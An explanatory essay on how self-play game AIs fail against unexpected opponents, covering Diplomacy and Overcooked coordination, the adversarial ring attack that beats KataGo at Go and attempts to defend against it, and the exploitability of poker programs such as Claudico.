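Human-like bots seem to be reasonable substitutes for people in this setting. Kaufman sees little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving them to a bot that matches that person at ordinary chess. A new queen-odds network gained about 50 points against bots in December 2025, and early results against people suggested a similar or larger gain. Joshi reports that search-contempt gained about 150 points against people online. Its gain against the fixed opponent was about 160 points,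 if the win percentages at 800 positions per move are treated as scores.

The substitutes are worst at imitating how people play under time limits. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, 2026) compares a new model with two rivals and finds that Maia-3, a recent member of the Maia family, does not take the clock into account and plays too strongly at low ratings. Buffett built the new model and so has an interest in the comparison. But a bot that never runs short of time cannot reproduce a difference like the one between Caruana's result and Benjamin's.

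### Fitting a poker strategy to an opponent's errors

The gains and risks of assuming a weak opponent are easier to calculate in poker. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over both seats, before any house fee, but it can win much less from a weak player than a strategy designed to exploit that player's errors.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one player can bet another 100 or check. Half the time this player has a hand that is certain to win, and otherwise a hand that is certain to lose. The opponent can't tell which, and calls a share c of the bets. On average, betting a winning hand earns 100 + 100c chips, bluffing with a losing hand earns 100 − 200c, and checking a losing hand earns nothing. The equilibrium strategy bets every winning hand and bluffs with half of the losing ones, so it earns

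0.5 × (100 + 100c) + 0.25 × (100 − 200c) = 75.

The result is 75 however often the opponent calls. The opponent cannot reduce it, but one who calls far too often loses no more than one who calls correctly.

A player who never bluffs earns 50 + 50c chips, where c is the fraction of bets the opponent calls. Against someone who calls 80% of bets, that is 90 chips, 15 more than the equilibrium strategy earns. If the opponent notices and starts calling only 20%, the player earns 60 chips, 15 less than the equilibrium strategy.

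The player can also misjudge the opponent. An opponent who calls 40% of bets overall will call more than half of the first 20 about 13% of the time. A player who relied on those 20 hands would stop bluffing, even though the opponent folds too much, and would earn 70 chips instead of 75.

Mixing the two strategies reduces both the gain and the risk. A player who follows the no-bluff strategy 40% of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise earns 81 chips against the frequent caller and at least 65 against any opponent.

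In the undergraduate thesis *CEO-Poker*, Li (2026) built a program around this kind of compromise. It combines a near-equilibrium policy with one fitted to the opponent, and a controller adjusts the balance between them. The program did not beat Slumbot, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium, but one version won substantially more than Slumbot did against opponents with clear weaknesses. Ranking the two by their direct games would therefore favor Slumbot, even though it won less against those weaker opponents.

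### Where equilibrium play gives no guarantee

The guarantee in poker depends on the two players having opposed interests. Anything that hurts the equilibrium player must help the opponent, and the opponent cannot gain more than the value of the game by changing strategy. If the players share interests, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A program trained by self-play might settle on the left and score 1 in every game against its copies. Among people who keep right, it would score 0. Further self-play can't fix this, because games between copies contain no information about which side people use.

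*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that in games that involve cooperation, the best play against a machine is not the best play against a person, and that this holds even with unlimited computing power. In its clearest example, programs that learned to communicate only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

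Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at the same time, and their units can support each other's attacks. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. If nobody gets a majority of the centres, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared numbers. An average player scores one seventh, about 14%.

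Bakhtin and colleagues' earlier program, DORA, learned entirely from self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, its strength depended on who the other players were. A single agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human games. DORA had found a way of playing that worked well when everyone followed it but was very different from the way people play.

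For their next program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained a model to imitate people, then had each player in self-play maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from the imitation model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The larger λ is, the more the program favors staying close to the human model over increasing its reward. In the simplest case, the program chooses each move with a probability proportional to the human model's probability for that move times exp(reward/λ). Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B earns 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses A about 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses B.

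No single value of λ describes everyone, so the method draws from a range of values to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees. Diplodocus uses that range to predict the other players' moves but chooses its own with a low λ. It therefore looks for moves that are strong when the others play like people.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and some older programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. All players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and an Elo model ranked them first and third. Each game had six people and one program, so these results are much better evidence about play with people than DORA's.

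In the video game Overcooked, two players share the goal of preparing soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents trained to work with that model. The same gap appeared with real people, but it was smaller than with the model.

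Later researchers tried training with a variety of partners, but variety helps only if it includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is the most efficient choice, so all the training partners make it. An agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who prefers tomato soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on deliberately different ways of working together. In one kitchen layout, its method, CoMeDi, was the only one to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner.

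*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. The researchers asked 73 people to play with agents from six methods, including CoMeDi, in two layouts. They report that their agents coordinated better than those from earlier methods, both with people and with models that imitate people.

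## Go programs and the positions self-play never taught them

Go players have none of the shared interests that made self-play unreliable in Diplomacy and Overcooked, so self-play could in principle have made KataGo impossible to exploit. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, yet it had a flaw that let a skilled amateur beat it in almost every game.

### The rules that matter

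In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

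A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Each side then scores one point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that only its own stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them. The rules that programs use leave almost all dead stones in place, so a player who wants the points around them has to capture them before passing.

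### How KataGo learns and what it rarely sees

KataGo explores continuations one position at a time, favouring moves that its neural network rates highly or that have led to good results so far. Each position it adds to the search counts as one visit. After a fixed number of visits, the program usually plays the move it has explored most.

Training on self-play games brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next games. The mid-2022 version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

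Without search, this network plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at about 4500, on a scale where the world's best player was rated 3845. That player would have an expected score of about 2% against the network. The estimate comes from a chain of matches between programs, linked to human play mainly through ELF OpenGo, an older program that beat four leading professionals 20–0. The team acknowledges that the estimate depends on ratings carrying over from one set of opponents to another.

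KataGo's self-play games seldom reach positions where a large group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, estimates in the comments on the online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

Wu thinks the structure of the network made these rings hard to judge. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right answer on a branching chain of stones, but on a ring the total can return to where it started and include the same liberties again, which makes the group look much safer than it is.

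This simple method works in more than 99.9% of games, so training provides little pressure to learn a more complicated one. Wu was over 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right, and supported it with edited positions. When an edit broke the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, the program no longer misjudged the position.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues did not start from this theory and learned of the weakness only after their program had found it. They trained an adversarial policy against one fixed version of KataGo, which they call the victim and which could not adapt during the training. The researchers could submit any position to the victim's network and see its output, but their method did not use the network's internal weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

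The adversary started from random weights. Its smaller network used about one forty-eighth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position. It learned by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and it trained only on its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would not help it win.

The team also changed the adversary's search to take the victim's moves from the victim's own network, so the adversary could plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo would actually make. This method leaves out the victim's search, so it underestimates a victim that searches. A more accurate version simulated that search too, but it multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

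An adversary that loses every game learns very little, so the team used a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo without search and moved on when it won more than half its games. After it reached the latest version, the team raised the threshold to 75% and kept doubling the victim's search, eventually to 131,072 visits per move.

### The passing exploit and its patch

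The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the area around them, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

An attack made KataGo, playing without search, pass and lose in 247 of 250 games. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but one move later it lost by an average of 86. The attack used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. It stopped working once KataGo used 32 or more visits per move.

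KataGo lost under the computer rules it was set to use, though a human player might say it had won because the scattered stones were dead. Wang and colleagues reply that these rules were at least as common in KataGo's training as any other set, and that they had turned off the features that help it play under human conventions. But the result is weak evidence of how KataGo would perform against people, who would normally agree to remove the dead stones.

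The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was permanently its own. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch barely affected normal strength, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. But it created another weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in an area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the patched version, though it lost to the original.

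### The ring exploit

When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched version, the new adversary learned to use rings. It builds a small group in an area that KataGo is about to take over. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside or by breaking out, but its network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

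In one game the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began building the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone with a few months' experience might find. It then played another 109 moves in a lost position. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

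The adversary used 600 visits per move in every match in the table.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Whether the adversary wins or loses, the margin is usually large because it gives up most of the board to build its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, shows the adversary winning six games at this setting by 89.5 to 167.5 points and losing two by 127.5 and 282.5.

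More search does help KataGo. The team took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary also learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of one V100 graphics processor running for about 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues put that at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put it at 10%, because they estimated that KataGo's training used more compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate, won 94% of games against the patched version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

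The adversary is a very weak Go player in general. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then opened it to the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. Playing strength is clearly not transitive here, since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat novices, yet a novice beats the program that beats KataGo.

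The adversary was at some disadvantage in these tests because its search predicted that people would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would change much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. At one stage of training, it did worse against an early, weak version than against the latest. The weak version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

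### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, was the expert who learned the trick from the adversary's games. He is an amateur like Tony Wang, but a far stronger one. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts his level at about 6-dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. Even novices can beat the adversary, but the evidence that an amateur can beat KataGo comes from an expert's play.

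Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a bot that ran a custom version of KataGo. The bot had no connection with anyone on the team and was the strongest available there at the time. *Human games*, the project's page on these matches, explains that Pelrine captured a ring in the lost game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, the true win rate could be from about 68% to over 99%.

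Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. With nine stones, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, at 100,000 visits per move. At 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero.

Years of public play had not exposed the flaw. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before their program did. In terms of the earlier worked example, almost none of KataGo's opponents had been exploiters, so its results did not reflect the weakness. A machine search found it, and after the team published its games, other people used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF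 OpenGo and two more Go programs.

### Objections to the Go results

One objection in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is that people only carried out a strategy discovered through extensive machine search. Its author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win. Who deserves the credit doesn't matter for predicting results, because KataGo will lose to a skilled opponent who knows the trick, wherever that opponent learned it. The difficulty of finding the trick does affect how soon such opponents appear, and without the machine search they might not have appeared for years.

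Another objection is that the adversary rarely beat other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). One commenter concluded that the weakness was specific to KataGo, but withdrew the point after a member of the team replied. The team member calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in the top 250, yet this adversary loses to novices. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies while playing programs that chose different moves.

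Wu gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo test positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly. Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero also suggest that the flaw is much more serious than the adversary's 6.1% win rate implies. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in the nine games against Pelrine, but Pelrine also beat it at 100,000 visits. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new opponent, which the adversary could not do without more training.

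Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But KataGo had other weaknesses before this one, and its developer had to fix them by hand, which is possible only once somebody has noticed them. For example, self-play programs struggle with ladders, a simple chase across the board that beginners learn early, so KataGo uses a separate piece of code to work them out. Its developer also added positions from some very complicated openings to the training games.

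### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested whether better training or a different network could remove the flaw. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid, and that an adversary could not beat reliably without a large training budget. They trained a new adversary against each defended version. The table gives their results and an earlier one from Wang and colleagues for May 2023. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute with the defended program's.

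| Defended version | New attack | Attack's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
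| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round ring attack | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | "Atari" ring attack | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | "Stall" ring attack | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In December 2022, Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-picked positions with rings. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variations. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits.

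Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the seeded versions, and it reached a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. It still used rings but had become more specialised, and its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%. The team roughly estimated that reaching 90% against the May 2023 version would take 10,000 GPU-days, whereas about 1,200 had been enough to reach 94% against the patched version without seeding. Seeding greatly increased the compute the attack needed but did not stop it.

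Tseng and colleagues' gift attack exploits a different kind of weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. Go rules forbid a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here that move would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits.

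In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 version. After only 293 more GPU-days, it was making larger rings and won 75% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

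The team also alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. The final KataGo won most of its games against each earlier adversary when it used at least 16 visits. But at 4,096 visits it lost 59% of its games against the ninth-round adversary, which it had not trained against.

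Two more adversaries trained against the final version without access to the intermediate versions. The "atari" adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the "stall" adversary passes for its first few moves. Both won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096. This is partial evidence that the defence works, though the ninth-round adversary shows that attacks with high win rates at 4,096 visits still existed.

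All these adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. To a person, they are variations on one trick, and the same defence works against all of them. Learning to handle one variation did not reliably help KataGo with the next. The nine rounds of attack needed to find the variations took about 5,100 GPU-days, compared with about 280 for the nine rounds of defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training might succeed if finding varied attacks took less computation.

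The defended version was about 107 rating points weaker at normal Go than the original and lost 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. A developer who chose between them based on those games would keep the original, which has the more serious flaw.

Wu's explanation depends partly on convolutional networks passing information only between neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program reached about the level of a top professional. The original adversary, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

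The adversary that attacked the transformer used more than four times the transformer's training compute, counting the original attack on KataGo. The additional training alone took 409 GPU-days, almost three quarters of what the transformer needed. Still, the attack shows that the flaw does not depend on convolution. General skill did not remove the flaw either, since the transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger.

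The transformer also lost to the ring attack on 13-by-13 boards, and it misjudged a ring that the team built on an 11-by-11 board. These failures suggest that the problem was not only that its 16 layers were too few to follow a ring across a full-sized board. Black was winning on the 11-by-11 board, yet at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced the estimate to 1.7%, which was about right.

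Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because each program learns from an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. That is plausible, but the transformer learned from self-play too, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of self-play from a more general weakness of neural networks. The experiment is also consistent with Wu's point about rare positions, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, since networks that had trained on many rings still lost to new ones.

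### People against the defended programs

Pelrine tried several of the new attacks after studying the adversaries' games, again without computer help during play. His results did not match the adversaries' win rates. The adversary won 91% of its games with the gift attack at 512 visits, but Pelrine succeeded only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. The attack requires KataGo to search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to calculate what follows, and a person can't control that balance precisely.

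Using the ring with a fixed inner shape, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits. With the larger ring, Pelrine beat the same version on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. Pelrine sought one win in each case, so these results do not give reliable win rates. They suggest that seeded training made KataGo considerably harder for a person to exploit, although an expert still could.

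Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, found a different weakness in the transformer. He played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening, gained an early advantage and won. Early versions of KataGo had also handled this opening badly, until its developer added positions from it to the training games. The transformer never received that extra training. The team asked Li to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won.

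The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month. Their results show that about 17 months of seeded training had not removed the ring flaw, but not whether the flaw persists in KataGo's 2025 and 2026 versions.

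## Poker programs whose errors other programs did not punish

KataGo's developer did not know about its flaw until other researchers trained a program that found it. Poker developers had a better idea of where their programs would be weak, because they had simplified the game to make it small enough to solve. The programs still won competitions, since rival programs relied on similar simplifications and did not adapt to exploit mistakes.

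### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

Most research on poker programs uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a game for two players. In research matches, one player starts by putting in a small blind of 50 chips and the other a big blind of 100. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up. Players bet in four rounds, one before any shared cards appear, one after the first three, and one after each of the other two.

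A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. If nobody folds, the player with the better five-card hand wins the pot. In research matches, both players start every hand with 20,000 chips.

Someone who folds every hand alternately loses the small blind and the big blind, an average of 750 mbb/hand. Moravčík and colleagues write that professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable win rate.

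Because players can bet any amount, the game has more than 10^160 decision points. The version with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14, and a program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015.

### Solving a smaller game

Until about 2016, the strongest no-limit programs solved a much smaller game, called an abstraction. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes the usual method. Developers grouped hands with similar strength and similar chances of improving, and the program played every hand in a group the same way. Developers also allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot. The resulting game had around 10^14 situations.

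The program then approximated an equilibrium of the small game through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. After each pass through the game, the algorithm gives more weight to actions that would have done better than the ones it chose. The average of its strategies across all passes gradually approaches an equilibrium.

That equilibrium is safe only in the small game. In the real game, the program may play two hands the same way when it should play them differently, and its opponent can make bets that the small game does not include.

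The poker program Claudico shows how both problems arise. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes how Ganzfried, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Their equilibrium calculation ran for several months on 961 processor cores.

### Converting a real bet into one the program knows

When an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes it knew. If those sizes were A and B and the real bet was x, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of choosing A was

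f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Suppose the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes are a check (0) and a quarter of the pot (0.25). The formula gives 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6. One time in six, Claudico would respond as if the opponent had checked, and otherwise as if the bet were 125 chips. If it called, the real pot would be 700 chips, but it would play the next round as if the pot were 500 or 750. The error can grow in later rounds, because the program chooses its own bets as fractions of the pot.

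In one hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded after putting in about half of its 20,000 chips. It needed a 25% chance of winning to justify calling, and it had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. The conversion had shrunk an earlier raise, so Claudico was using a strategy for a player who had put in only about 7,000 chips. That player would have to call 13,000 for a final pot of 40,000, and would need a 32.5% chance of winning to justify it.

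Claudico also folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Its opponent had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico was programmed to recognize. Claudico treated the raise as a call, which had only about a 3% chance of happening, and then badly underestimated the pot.

Adding more bet sizes reduces these errors but makes the abstraction larger and harder to solve. Some programs from the University of Alberta made unusual bets so that the real pot would match the one they assumed, but such a bet can be a mistake. Claudico avoided the problem in the last betting round by calculating a new strategy with the correct pot size.

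Grouping hands caused a different error. Claudico once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with a very weak hand, when three of the shared cards were spades. Such a bet can be a good bluff, but it works better if the bluffer holds a spade, because the opponent is then less likely to have a flush and call. Claudico put equally weak hands in one group whether or not they contained a spade, so it could not choose the ones with a spade for bluffing.

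Claudico's developers removed these very large bets partway through a match against professionals. Dong Kim, one of the players, later told Ganzfried that the professionals' own analysis showed the bets had been making money for Claudico. A theoretical weakness can therefore lose no money against opponents who do not know how to respond to it, even when they are among the best in the world.

Other programs did little to expose such errors. As Ganzfried notes, they mostly played fixed approximations of an equilibrium, so they did not adjust their play to make an opponent repeat a mistake. They also used only a few bet sizes, often including the same standard ones.

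### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is too large for researchers to calculate a best response to a poker program, so Lisý and Bowling developed a simpler attacker called local best response. It requires the probability that the program would take each action with every possible hand, which a human opponent never has.

The attacker starts by treating all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. When the program acts, the attacker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a computer can do this exactly.

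The attacker then compares its options by looking one action ahead. It assumes that, unless the program folds immediately, both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding has a value of 0. If w is the attacker's chance of winning at the end, the value of calling is

w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.

For a bet or raise of b chips on top of any call, let f be the chance that the program folds, and let v be the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. The value is

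f × pot + (1 − f) × [v × (pot + b) − (1 − v) × (cost of calling + b)].

The attacker calculates this for every bet size on its list and takes the most valuable action.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last round, the attacker's hand cannot win, and the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. The program checks, which it does with 25% of strong hands and 75% of weak ones, so the chance that its hand is weak rises from 50% to 75%. If the attacker bets 100, the program will call with every strong hand and a fifth of the weak ones. It folds 60% of the time, so the bluff earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips on average. An attacker who did not update on the check would expect the program to fold only 40% of the time and would not bluff.

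The attacker plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The true figure may be much higher, because the attacker doesn't plan its later bets.

A program that always calls shows the effect of this short-sightedness. The best response to it wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the shared cards and going all-in if its hand is probably ahead. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was the favorite. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

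Local best response played against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition and one with no card grouping, called Full Cards. Full Cards' strategy covered only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it played with half the usual chips. The table shows how much local best response won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). In the tests where it was allowed to bet, it did so only in the last two rounds.

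| Program | Attacker can only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Each competition program lost more than 3,000 mbb/hand in at least one setting, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The attacker won nearly as much, and sometimes more, when it used only bet sizes already built into the programs, so most of the loss came from the way they grouped cards.

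Full Cards shows the separate effect of limiting bet sizes. Even a true best response could win only 90 mbb/hand from it when restricted to the same bet sizes. Local best response won 2,403 mbb/hand using 56 bet sizes. It still won 1,981 when Full Cards treated each unfamiliar bet as one of the nearest sizes in its own set, chosen at random, as Claudico did. A test against programs that used the same few sizes would have made Full Cards look almost impossible to exploit.

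### What the computer poker competition measured

The competition results showed none of this. According to Lisý and Bowling, less than 24 mbb/hand separated the top three programs of 2016 in their games against each other. Slumbot finished slightly ahead of Act1, but local best response won about 700 mbb/hand more from Slumbot than from Act1. These winnings are only lower bounds on each program's exploitability, so Act1 isn't certain to be the less exploitable program.

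The competition ranked programs in two ways. One ranking used total winnings against all entrants, so a program could place high by winning heavily against weak ones. The other repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total, so the final places depended on games among the strongest.

Spice (2016) reports in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came first by total winnings and third by elimination, but Lisý and Bowling list it as the winner by elimination. If Spice is right, the winner depended on which machine opponents counted. Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8 but expected it to be highly exploitable, because its developers had simplified its strategy further to meet the competition's storage limit.

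Tartanian7, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, won both rankings in 2014 and beat every opponent by a statistically significant margin. Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, and Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, call it the world's strongest program for this game.

### Claudico against four professionals

In April and May 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands at a casino in Pittsburgh against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, four of the best players of this form of poker. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers put the players in pairs. Each player received the cards that Claudico held against his partner.

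The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/hand with a big blind of 100 chips. The table compares this with the other margins.

| Result | mbb/hand |
|---|---|
| Gaps between the top three competition programs, 2016 | Under 24 |
| Win rate that professionals consider sizable | 50 |
| Professionals' win over Claudico, 2015 | 91.6 |
| Loss from folding every hand | 750 |
| Local best response's win over each competition program tested | Over 3,000 |

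Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico, so nobody knows how much local best response would have won from it. Claudico's recalculation in the last round may have made it harder to exploit than the programs they did test. If it was about as exploitable as those programs, the professionals won only a small part of what could be won. That would not be surprising, because they had to infer its strategy from its play, while local best response uses a program's exact action probabilities.

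Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), calls the match a statistical tie. Ganzfried calls it a fairly decisive human win, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) puts the result "on the very edge of the statistical test".

The Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* reports that Polk rejected the idea of a tie and doubted that the developers would have called it one if Claudico had been ahead by as much. With a few hundred hands left, the professionals had come out ahead on nine of 13 full days. That adds little evidence against a tie, since an evenly matched team would do at least as well about 13% of the time.

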